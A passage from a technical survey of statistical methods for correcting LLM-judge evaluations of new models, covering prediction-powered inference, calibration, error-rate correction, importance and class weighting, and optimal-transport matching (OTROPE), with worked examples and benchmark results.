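$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N s(\tilde x_j,\tilde a_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i - s(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

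where $s$ is the judge's score and $y_i$ the reference label. The method assumes that both sets of responses come from the same source. To see what happens when they don't, let $\bar r_\pi$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average residuals on the new and the old model's responses. The first term has expected value $V(\pi) - \bar r_\pi$, because a residual is the reference label minus the score. The second has expected value $\bar r_0$. Therefore

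$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{PPI}}] - V(\pi) = \bar r_0 - \bar r_\pi.$$

Xiang and colleagues show that the bias is the average residual under the old policy minus the average residual under the new one. A judge that scores everything 0.1 too high causes no bias, because the two averages are equal. At the three-reply help desk, the average residual is −0.04 under the old policy and −0.20 under the new one, so the unweighted correction from the earlier table is 0.16 too high, giving 0.74 instead of 0.58.

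If all the labels come from the old model, the correction adds the same constant to every model's score. This can repair the general level of the scores, but it doesn't change the differences between models, so any mistakes in the judge's ranking remain.

Even so, the correction often helps, because two models' residuals are usually somewhat similar. Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer responses from a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers. They used a panel of small language models as the judge and 1,600 labeled responses from other models to correct it. The panel's uncorrected estimates were off by 0.26 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers combined its votes. The correction reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.10, which are still too large to compare models that are close in quality.

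### Learning a map from scores to labels

An evaluator can learn which reference label to expect for each score instead of adding one constant. Landesberg and Narayan build this calibration in four steps.

They start with a monotone fit, which is the function of the judge's score that has the smallest squared distance from the reference labels among all functions that never decrease. Suppose four responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and labels of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle two labels are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their average and predicts 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. Averaging neighbors this way leaves the overall mean unchanged, here at 0.4.

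They then add response length as an input, since many judges give long responses higher scores than they deserve. A flexible regression predicts the label from the score and the length. The evaluator ranks the responses by this prediction and fits the monotone function to the ranks. Two responses with the same score can now have different predicted labels if one is much longer.

The third step is cross-fitting. Because a monotone fit matches the mean of its own training labels, the residuals on those labels average exactly zero, however badly the map would do on other data. The evaluator therefore divides the labels into groups and predicts each group with a map fitted to the others. With $f$ for the full map, $f^{(-i)}$ for the map fitted without record $i$'s group, and $L$ for the labeled set, the estimate is

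$$\hat V = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(\tilde s_j) + \frac1{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\big(y_i - f^{(-i)}(s_i)\big).$$

This is prediction-powered inference with a calibrated score in place of the raw one. It has the same kind of bias when the model changes, but the bias now depends on the residuals of the calibration map.

The confidence interval also has to include the uncertainty in the map, which is fitted to a limited number of labels. Landesberg and Narayan resample the prompts 2,000 times, refit the map each time and recompute the estimate. With 1,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, uncertainty about the map accounted for about 90% of the total variance, which an interval that treats the map as exact would leave out.

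In the help desk example, the judge scores replies A and B, the only two the old policy sends, at 0.7. The average reference label at that score is 0.66. Reply C scores 0.9, above anything in the labeled data, so the monotone fit stays flat and predicts 0.66 for it as well. The new policy's estimate is therefore 0.66. The error falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but only because calibration has returned the old policy's value. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a warning when more than 5% of a new model's scores fall outside the range of the labeled ones, and here 40% do.

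### Accuracy and interval coverage

In their benchmark of five policies, with GPT-5's scores as the reference labels, calibration greatly improved the confidence intervals. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the reference value for the direct method:

| Scores | How the interval treats the map | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No map | 0% |
| Calibrated | As exact | 15–52% |
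| Calibrated | Refitted with one group of labels left out at a time | 70–89% |
| Calibrated, with residual term | Refitted in 2,000 resamples | 93–99% |

The ranges cover samples of 250 to 2,500 prompts with labels for 5% or 25% of them. The coverage figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful policy, for which calibration fails.

The root mean squared error fell from 0.083 with raw scores to 0.022 with the monotone fit. The ranking of policies improved less. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of policy pairs correctly, the monotone fit 91.8%, and the fit with response length 94.4%. The monotone fit never reverses the judge's ordering of two responses, so it can do little to correct the ranking. Adding length helped more because it provides information that the score lacks. The doubly robust estimator did no better, as reported in the previous section.

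Calibration was also cheap in this benchmark. With 5,000 prompts, labeling every response from all five policies with GPT-5 would have cost \$55. Scoring them with the cheap judge and labeling 250 responses cost \$4.05, and the estimates ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly. The \$4.05 excludes labels for checking the map on each new policy. If people supplied the labels, those checks could become the largest expense.

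### Checking the map on a new model

The calibrated estimate is right on average for a new model if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[y - f(s)\big] = 0.$$

This condition, called *transport*, requires the map learned from one model's responses to have zero average error on another's. Transport can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the new model may write in a style that the judge scores too highly.

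Landesberg and Narayan propose testing whether the map still holds for a new model. The evaluator collects reference labels for 50 to 200 of the new model's responses, averages the residuals, and checks whether the average differs significantly from zero. If it does, the evaluator either fits a new map with labels for that model's responses or declines to report a value for the model. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps the existing map.

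In the benchmark, only the deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with the average residual of −0.31 mentioned in the second section. It still ranked last on its calibrated scores, so the failure affected only its estimated value. A separate experiment used programming problems with unit tests as the reference. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), meaning the map overrated the code, which could reflect self-preference.

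A small test detects only large failures. The table gives the average residual that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, for graded labels whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and for yes/no labels with a standard deviation of 0.45:

| Labels from the new model | Graded labels | Yes/no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

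Fifty labels are enough to detect an average residual of −0.31, but with 200 yes/no labels, the test would miss an average residual of −0.065 about half the time. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the bias is smaller than the difference between two similar models. The confidence interval for the average residual is more informative than the pass/fail result because it shows how large a bias is still consistent with the labels.

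The evaluator can also use these labels in the estimate, by adding their average residual to the new model's average calibrated score. This is prediction-powered inference with labels on the new model's responses, and it is unbiased even if the map does not transport to the new model. Its precision depends mainly on the number of new labels, and with 50 labels the added standard error is about 0.03. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the map where possible, because a single constant corrects only the overall mean.

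An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. The help desk's map predicts 0.66 for both A and B, whose true rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, so it is 0.04 too low for A and 0.16 too high for B. Under the old policy's mix of 80% A and 20% B, these errors average to zero. A new policy with the same mix would pass the test, although the map would be wrong for every customer. If the mix later changed, the average error would no longer be zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest examining the residuals separately in ten bands of the score. With 100 labels, each band has only ten, and its average residual has a standard error of about 0.06 even with graded labels. Separate checks for languages, topics or groups of users need correspondingly larger samples, and all these checks need new samples if the judge or the stream of prompts changes over time.

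The gains from voting rules for panels of judges may also not carry over to a new model's responses, because Li fitted and tested the rules on random halves of the same benchmarks.

### Correcting with error rates

For yes/no verdicts there is an older alternative. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judged success rate $p$ equals $(1-Sp) + J\,V$, so the evaluator solves for $V$:

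$$\hat V = \frac{\hat p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a judged rate of 0.69, the corrected rate is $0.39/0.6 = 0.65$. Lee and colleagues adapted the method to language-model judges, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in $Se$ and $Sp$. They tested it on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the comparisons to measure the error rates. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

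This correction, prediction-powered inference and calibration are closer than they look. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare them as different ways to predict a human label from a verdict, and Fiedler derives the link to error rates. With yes/no verdicts and labels from the old model, all three have the form

$$\hat V = \bar y_0 + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}}),$$

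where $\bar y_0$ is the old model's average reference label and the $\hat p$ are judged success rates. Prediction-powered inference sets $\lambda = 1$. Calibration uses the slope of the reference labels on the verdicts, and a version called PPI++ approaches the same value when it chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. Correction by error rates sets $\lambda = 1/J$.

If both sets of responses come from the same model, the difference in parentheses averages zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate and the choice of $\lambda$ affects only precision. If they come from two different models, the comparison is meant to measure that difference, and $\lambda$ determines how much of it enters the estimate.

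The two-reply help desk from the second section shows the consequences. The old policy's value is 0.55, the new one's is 0.65, and the judge's verdicts on the old policy have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In one case the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new policy's replies. In the other, it rejects more of them, so both numbers become 0.8:

| Method | $\lambda$ | Same error rates | Changed error rates |
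|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Calibration | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Correction by error rates | 1.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Truth | | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the judge's error rates stay the same, only the correction built on them is right. Calibration fails because the share of good replies has changed. Among the old policy's accepted replies, 79% were good. The new policy produces more good replies overall, so 85% of its accepted replies are good, but the calibration map still predicts 79%. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that even if the judge treats good and bad answers consistently, the chance that an accepted answer is good depends on how many answers are good. A better model produces more good answers by definition, so calibration and prediction-powered inference understate the improvement, though they still rank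 the policies correctly in this case.

When the error rates change, all three corrections give the better policy an estimate below the old policy's 0.55, and correction by error rates has the largest error. The judge's uncorrected scores also rank the policies in the wrong order, because the old policy scores 0.63. Dividing by $J$ restores a difference that the judge's errors had shrunk, but it also magnifies any difference that the errors created.

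In Xiang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 as the new model and Chatbot Arena labels from an older one, ordinary prediction-powered inference was off by 0.09 and PPI++ by 0.30. The choice of $\lambda$ probably explains the difference. Minimizing the variance tends to give a small $\lambda$ when the judge is weak, which pulls the estimate toward the old model's success rate.

### Precision against protection from shifts

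Correction by error rates is less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that, with labels drawn at random from the responses under evaluation, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. For the judge above, a true success rate of 0.65, 200 such labels and unlimited verdicts, their formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | 0.034 |
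| Prediction-powered inference | 0.029 |
| PPI++ | 0.026 |
| Correction by error rates | 0.043 |

Correcting the judge using its error rates is worse here than ignoring it and averaging the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if $J$ exceeds about 0.71, which means at least 85% accuracy on good and bad answers alike. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena qualified, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. The result assumes the evaluator could have labeled the new model's responses instead, which isn't an option for someone who has only old labels.

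Landesberg and Narayan compared continuous calibration with correction by error rates on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, where the judge's $J$ averaged 0.41. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but the calibrated intervals were one-ninth as wide (±0.015 instead of ±0.135). Part of the gain comes from keeping the judge's continuous score, which a yes/no verdict discards. The size of the gain may differ on other data. For yes/no verdicts with equal error rates and a win rate of one half, Chen and colleagues' formulas make the standard error of PPI++ smaller than that of correction by error rates by a factor of $1/J$, or about 2.4 here. The remaining factor of almost four would have to come from the continuous scores or from details of the experiment.

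They then changed the share of wins in the labeled set and left the test set at about 51%. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the labels were wins and 0.14 too high when 70% were. The bias of the error-rate correction stayed below 0.007. The calibration bias stayed at roughly 70% of the gap in win share between the two sets. At that rate, a model 5 percentage points better than the old one would appear only about 1.5 points better.

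Correcting a judge's verdicts can make a wrong result worse if the judge grades one model less accurately than another and the correction uses the same error rates for both. In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on biology, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers. The raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind with one judge and 12 points behind with the other. Correcting them with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

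Labels from each model's own responses helped but didn't solve the problem. With separate error rates, the interval for the first judge ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because dividing by a $J$ near zero magnifies the noise. PPI++ with separate labels ranked the models correctly, but it put Gemma ahead by 15 and 14 points, about three times the true gap.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two, before sharing error rates. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing them, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero for both judges, but shared error rates still put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind when the models were practically tied. Two models can have the same $J$ but different specificities, as the second section showed.

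An evaluator with only old labels therefore has to decide which quantity is more likely to have stayed the same. If the new model writes much like the old one but is right more often, stable error rates are the more plausible assumption. If its style differs, neither assumption is safe. The only direct evidence for either assumption comes from labels on the new model's own responses.

### Labels from the wrong raters

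The people who labeled the data can also differ from the real users. A company may want to know how its users would rate a health chatbot, but have ratings only from online workers, who tend to be younger. Some workers also skip upsetting content, so the missing ratings aren't a random sample. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both problems with a doubly robust estimator.

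Each label's weight is the share of that kind of rater and content in real use, divided by its share in the recruited sample and by the chance that such a rater finishes the task. Suppose younger people rate the chatbot 0.8 and older people 0.6, and that 70% of real users are older. The company recruits 80 younger workers and 20 older ones, and half of the older ones quit. The plain average of the 90 ratings is 0.78. Each younger worker's rating has a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, and each older worker's has a weight of $0.7/0.2/0.5 = 7$. The weighted sum divided by the 100 recruits is 0.66, which is the average among real users.

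The estimator applies these weights to the errors of a model that predicts human ratings. One of that model's inputs is a *persona rating*, which a language model gives when prompted to answer as a person of a certain age, background or expertise. The persona rating can be inaccurate as long as it helps predict the human ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on one synthetic dataset and two built from real ratings of conversations, varying how representative the labeled sample was and how good the persona ratings were. PPI++ and a more flexible variant assume that labels are missing at random, and their intervals often missed the true value when that assumption failed. The doubly robust intervals remained valid under stronger distortions. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations.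 It also needs ratings from every relevant group, because weighting can't make up for a group with no ratings.

### Logs in which users chose the model

All of these corrections assume the reference labels are correct on average. As the first section noted, ratings can violate this assumption when users pick the model themselves. Suppose half of a site's readers rate concise summaries 0.9 and detailed ones 0.5, while the other half rate them 0.5 and 0.8. Averaged over all readers, a concise model scores 0.70 and a detailed one 0.65. If the first group always chooses the concise model and the second group splits evenly, the logged averages are 0.77 for the concise model and 0.80 for the detailed one. A judge calibrated on these ratings would learn to rank the detailed model first, even though readers overall prefer the concise one.

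Jin and Syrgkanis separate what a model would write from how readers would rate it. Replaying stored prompts answers the first question for any model. A small experiment that assigns models at random answers the second. Let $r^*(x,a)$ be the average rating in the experiment for response $a$ to prompt $x$. Their theorem states that a model $\pi$ has the value

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,a)\big].$$

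The expectation over $a$ comes from the replay. The proof uses the fact that random assignment makes a reader's tastes independent of the model they get. If tastes also don't influence what the model writes for a given prompt, then every response in the experiment reaches an ordinary mix of readers, and its average rating is what it would be if everyone used that model. In the example, concise summaries reach both groups equally and average 0.70. The theorem doesn't require the large log, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

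The theorem also requires that the replay reproduce what the model would write in use, that the model affect ratings only through its text, and that the experiment's prompts come from the population of interest. The first condition fails in long conversations, where the user's tastes shape the later messages. The second could fail if readers know which company's model they are using.

A support condition must also hold, which means that any response the replay can produce must be possible in the experiment for the same prompt and model. A model left out of the experiment therefore has no guaranteed estimate. With free text, the experiment will almost never contain the exact response that a replay produces, even if that response was possible, so the evaluator has to fit a predictor of $r^*$ and trust its predictions for similar texts. This brings back the problem of calibration on limited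 labels.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of fitting that model, some using only the experiment, some only the log, and the rest both. One test used summaries that 20 models had written of 48 news articles. A language-model judge had scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of reader weighed these qualities differently. The researchers drew artificial logs and experiments from this collection and measured *regret*, the average quality lost by recommending a model other than the best one for each article.

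Pooling the logged and experimental ratings, with a mixing weight chosen for accuracy on the experimental data, did best overall. Across 48 settings, its regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. The benefit of the log depended on the size of the experiment. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, pooling had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0121, and the log was no longer needed.

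A doubly robust correction using the experimental ratings reduced the error of the estimated model values from 0.048 to 0.039 when the reward model came from the log alone, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 when the reward model came from the experiment alone. With 20 models and 100 random assignments, each model would have about five ratings, and each rating would have a weight of 20. The correction removes the log's bias but adds noise from these few, heavily weighted ratings.

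The second test used software repairs for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The reward was a weighted combination of whether a patch fixed the issue and the patch's size, locality and focus on the issue. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each patch from side measurements, then fitted the rewards with experimental data. It had the lowest regret when fixing the issue had zero weight. Once that weight passed about 0.25, methods that used the logged outcomes did better, and at full weight the gap in regret was 0.04. The side measurements explained 35% of the variation in reward at zero weight but only 8% at full weight, so the compact description had lost most of the information about whether a patch worked.

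In both tests, the researchers built the log and the experiment from the same stored outputs, with one output for each task and model. The results compare ways of fitting the reward model when the theorem's main conditions hold by design, but they don't show how often those conditions hold on a real site.

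## Reweighting human labels by similarity of responses

Prediction-powered inference gives every old label the same weight, even when the new model never writes anything like the labeled response. Importance weights differ between labels, but they depend on the probability of the exact text and become unreliable for long responses. A third approach gives more weight to labels on responses that resemble the new model's, so a labeled response can stand in for similar ones missing from the log.

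### Weights for classes of similar actions

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed this idea for recommendation. They describe each action by features, such as a film's genre, and compute weights from the probabilities of the features instead of the actions. In the simplest case, the features sort the actions into classes, and every logged action in class $c$ gets the *marginalized weight*

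$$w(x,c) = \frac{\sum_{a\in c}\pi(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a\in c}\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

The old policy then only needs to give positive probability to each class that the new policy uses, even if it never took some of the actions.

Suppose replies B and C at the three-reply help desk are both detailed and form one class. The old policy sent detailed replies 20% of the time and the new one sends them 80% of the time, so each record of B has a weight of 4 instead of 2. With true labels, the estimate is $0.8\times 0.25\times 0.7 + 0.2\times 4\times 0.5 = 0.54$. Ordinary IPS gives 0.34, and the true value is 0.58. The remaining error of −0.04 arises because the estimate uses B's average reward for C, which makes up 40% of the new policy's replies and has an average reward 0.1 higher.

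The estimate is unbiased if the exact action has no further effect on the reward, given the context and the features. Saito and Joachims call this condition *no direct effect*. For classes, it means that all the actions in a class have the same true reward. We can't use a log to check this for an action it doesn't contain. The average weight no longer reveals missing support either. In this example, the class weights average 1 although 40% of the new policy's replies are unsupported.

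Finer classes make the condition more plausible but bring back the large weights. With one class per action, the estimator is ordinary IPS, and with a single class for all actions, it returns the old policy's average reward. In a simulation by Saito and Joachims, 20 yes/no features determined the reward of each of 1,000 actions. The mean squared error was lowest when the researchers hid four of these features from the estimator, because the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias.

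In their other simulations, the method helped most when there were many actions. With 10,000 records, the squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of the marginalized estimator for 10 actions and 12 times for 5,000. Removing support for up to 900 of 1,000 actions did no harm when the researchers supplied the true class weights, but estimated weights became less accurate. At the help desk, for example, an analyst who averages the ordinary weights of the logged detailed replies gets 2 instead of 4, because the average leaves out the probability of C.

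*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from the intermediate outputs of a reward model fitted to the log instead of from a catalog, and reports smaller errors than with predefined features.

### Correcting for the difference from a stand-in

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) uses a doubly robust estimator that applies class weights to a reward model's residuals instead of to the rewards. The estimator is unbiased if the reward model gets the differences between actions in the same class right, even if it is wrong about the class as a whole. If the reward model is a judge, its bias must therefore be the same for all actions in a class. For example, if detailed replies form a class, a judge that scores them all 0.2 too high meets the condition for that class, however much the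 replies differ in quality.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, use this estimator for items that the log never showed. In such systems, a candidate generator picks a short list of items and a policy chooses from the list, so a new generator can introduce new items. They cluster the old items and assign each new one to the nearest cluster, which ensures that every class contains an old item. The bias is

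$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\,\big(\bar r_0(x,c) - \bar r_\pi(x,c)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the new policy's probability of class $c$, and $\bar r_0$ and $\bar r_\pi$ are the average residuals in that class under the old and new policies. The same formula with rewards in place of residuals gives the bias of the simpler estimator. At the help desk, the result depends on which reply stands in for C:

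| Stand-in for reply C | Weighted rewards | Judge plus weighted residuals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Reply B | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Reply A | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Truth | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Reply A's reward can reasonably stand in for reply C's, since they differ by only 0.1. But the judge's error is 0 on A and 0.3 on C, so A's error is a poor estimate of C's. Classes for residuals should therefore group actions on which the judge makes similar errors.

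Wang and colleagues tested the method on a fashion store's log with 80 items, from which they removed 40. The root mean squared error was 0.0013 for the ordinary doubly robust estimator and 0.00070 with class weights. A simpler method, which rescaled the new policy's probabilities to cover only the old items, reached 0.00075, so the classes added little. They helped more when the log kept only 30% of the items, where the squared error was about one-seventh of the simpler method's. Fitting the reward model to differences between items in the same class, instead of to the rewards, reduced the squared error by a further 58%.

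Text has no ready-made classes, but distances between texts can replace them. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao et al., 2025) studies a system that picks a prompt, has a fixed language model write a film description from it, and records whether the user responds. The paper's weights compare how likely the old and new policies are to produce a sentence near the logged one, so the old policy only has to have been able to write sentences similar to the new policy's. The paper uses these weights to train policies for choosing prompts. Estimating the old policy's probabilities requires drawing many new sentences from it, so the old system must still be available.

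### Matching old responses to new ones

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, needs neither classes nor the probabilities of any text. It needs labeled responses from the old model and unlabeled ones from the new model:

1. The judge scores all the responses, and the evaluator computes the residual for each labeled one.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings near each other.
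3. The evaluator measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between every labeled response $i$ and every new response $j$.
4. An algorithm finds the weights for the labeled responses that match the new ones at the lowest cost.
5. The estimate is the judge's average score on the new responses plus the weighted sum of the residuals.

The fourth step is an *optimal transport* problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let $\omega_i$ be the weight of labeled response $i$ and $\Gamma_{ij}$ the part of it that moves to new response $j$. With $N$ new responses, the problem is

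$$\min_{\omega,\,\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\qquad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=\omega_i.$$

Transport problems usually fix both distributions in advance, but here the weights $\omega_i$ are free, which makes the solution simple. Every new response must receive a total weight of $1/N$, and that weight travels the shortest distance when it comes from the nearest labeled response. The best weight for a labeled response is therefore the share of new responses that have it as their nearest neighbor, as Reygner and Touboul (2020) prove in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*.

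Suppose that the embedding is a single number, and that there are three labeled responses and two new ones:

| Response | Position | Judge score | Reference label | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Old 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| New 1 | 6 | 0.8 | | |
| New 2 | 9 | 0.9 | | |

The nearest labeled response to New 1 is Old 2, at a distance of 2, and the nearest to New 2 is Old 3, at a distance of 1. Old 1, Old 2 and Old 3 therefore get weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the correction is $0.5\times(-0.1) + 0.5\times(-0.3) = -0.2$. The judge's average score on the new responses is 0.85, so the corrected estimate is 0.65. Prediction-powered inference would weight all three residuals equally and give a higher estimate, 0.72, because it includes Old 1, which resembles neither new response.

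In practice, Xiang and colleagues solve a smoothed version of the problem that spreads each new response's share over several labeled ones. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing.

### Overlap and smoothness

The correction is accurate if similar responses have similar residuals. Formally, the residual must depend on the response only through its embedding and change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This condition replaces that of no direct effect and applies to the judge's error instead of the reward. The correction's error on a given set of new responses is then at most $L$ times the average distance between those responses and their stand-ins.

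In the example, the average distance is 1.5. The residuals of Old 2 and Old 3 differ by 0.2 over a distance of 6, so $L$ is at least 0.033. If $L$ is 0.05, the correction is off by at most 0.075, and the average true reward of the two new responses lies between 0.575 and 0.725. As with the smoothness bounds for missing actions, the labels can show that a value of $L$ is too small but not that it is large enough.

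The method also requires overlap in the embedding, meaning that the old model must have some chance of producing a response near any that the new model gives. With overlap, the distances shrink toward zero as labels accumulate, and Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value. Reygner and Touboul show that without overlap, the average distance instead approaches how far the new responses are, on average, from the nearest response the old model could produce.

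Suppose the new model answers some technical questions with a script for the customer to run, which the old model never did, and these answers lie at position 30. Their nearest labeled response is Old 3, at a distance of 20, so they all receive its residual of −0.3. With $L = 0.05$, their true residuals could differ from this by up to 1 point. The weights still sum to 1 and the estimate looks normal, so an evaluator would notice the problem only by inspecting the distances.

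Smoothness can fail even when the distances are tiny. Suppose customers have 14 days to return a product, and the old model's replies always stated this correctly. The new model's replies are nearly identical, but a fifth of them give 30 days. Without information about the policy, the judge scores both versions 0.9, while the true reward is 0.9 for the correct reply and 0.1 for the wrong one. Because the embeddings are almost identical, each wrong reply is matched to a correct one and assigned a residual of 0 instead of −0.8. The estimate is then 0.16 too high. Labeling more of the old model's replies would not help, because none of them contain this mistake. Errors that change only a few words are especially concerning because both the judge and the embedding model may fail to detect them.

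Xiang and colleagues also prove a form of double robustness. If the judge's scores converge to the true rewards for every response, the estimate is consistent with any non-negative weights that sum to 1. This half of the result also covers the equal weights used in prediction-powered inference, so the advantage over that method depends on overlap and smoothness.

The distances shrink at a rate that depends on the dimension $d_0$ of the space the responses occupy. Xiang and colleagues prove that the part of the error that depends on the number of labels $n$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d_0}$, and they estimate that $d_0$ is between 24 and 29 for their data. At $d_0 = 24$, doubling the number of labels lowers this bound by only 3%, and halving the bound would take about 17 million times as many labels. If the method works on real text, it is probably because the judge's errors depend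 on a few broad features, such as topic or style, that even distant neighbors share.

### Results on RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preferences between pairs of responses. The policy value was the target's win rate against a pool of opponents. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the labels were for responses by Llama and Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of Claude and human writers. On Chatbot Arena, the labels were for responses by Koala 13B, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

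Five small language models acted as judges. The table gives mean absolute errors over ten repetitions. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from combining the judges with a small trained network and the second from a majority vote:

| Method | Claude and humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 / 0.123 | 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.088 / 0.130 | 0.065 / 0.093 |
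| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 / 0.097 | 0.139 / 0.122 | 0.086 / 0.124 | 0.075 / 0.108 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 / 0.118 | 0.138 / 0.135 | 0.301 / 0.365 | 0.196 / 0.234 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 / 0.066 | 0.103 / 0.088 | 0.049 / 0.029 | 0.010 / 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the lowest average error in every column. With small judges, it also had lower error than DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, but DeepSeek's scores weren't corrected with human labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the small judges were better.

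OTROPE's advantage on RewardBench 2 is uncertain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average error was 0.02 to 0.03 below the next best method's, but its standard deviation across repetitions was about 0.08. For the mixture, its standard deviation was 0.05 to 0.06. The other methods had standard deviations below 0.01. An evaluator who ran OTROPE once could easily have got a worse estimate than with prediction-powered inference. On Chatbot Arena, the standard deviations were between 0.007 and 0.018, and OTROPE's advantage was clear.

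Even these figures leave out most of the sampling error. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each repetition drew 1,400 of the 1,408 available labels and used the same 493 new responses, so the repetitions amount to little more than one trial per target. OTROPE's estimates varied a lot despite the nearly identical data, which suggests that they depended heavily on a few labels or on details of the fitting.

To check overlap, Xiang and colleagues divided each new response's distance to the nearest labeled response by its distance to the nearest other new response. The ratio averaged 0.98 on Chatbot Arena and almost 6 on RewardBench 2, which they take as a sign of weak overlap on RewardBench 2. But the distances to the labeled responses were similar on the two benchmarks, at about 0.86 and 0.95. The ratios differ mainly because RewardBench 2's new responses were very close to one another, probably because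 the same response appears in several comparisons. Even a ratio near 1 means only that the nearest labeled response is about as close as the nearest other new response, and both could be far away.

### Sensitivity to the embedding

The main experiments used an embedding model called bge-m3 and compressed its output to 128 dimensions. Xiang and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, a much simpler method that counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to the rarer ones. On Chatbot Arena with a majority vote, the errors were:

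| Method | GPT-4, bge-m3 | GPT-4, TF-IDF | GPT-3.5 Turbo, bge-m3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

For GPT-4, the doubly robust estimator did slightly better than OTROPE with TF-IDF, and OTROPE lost most of its advantage over prediction-powered inference. With the trained combination of judges, the error for GPT-4 fell to 0.013 for OTROPE and from 0.086 to 0.028 for prediction-powered inference. However, the combination is a network that takes the embedding as an input, so changing the embedding also changed the judge.

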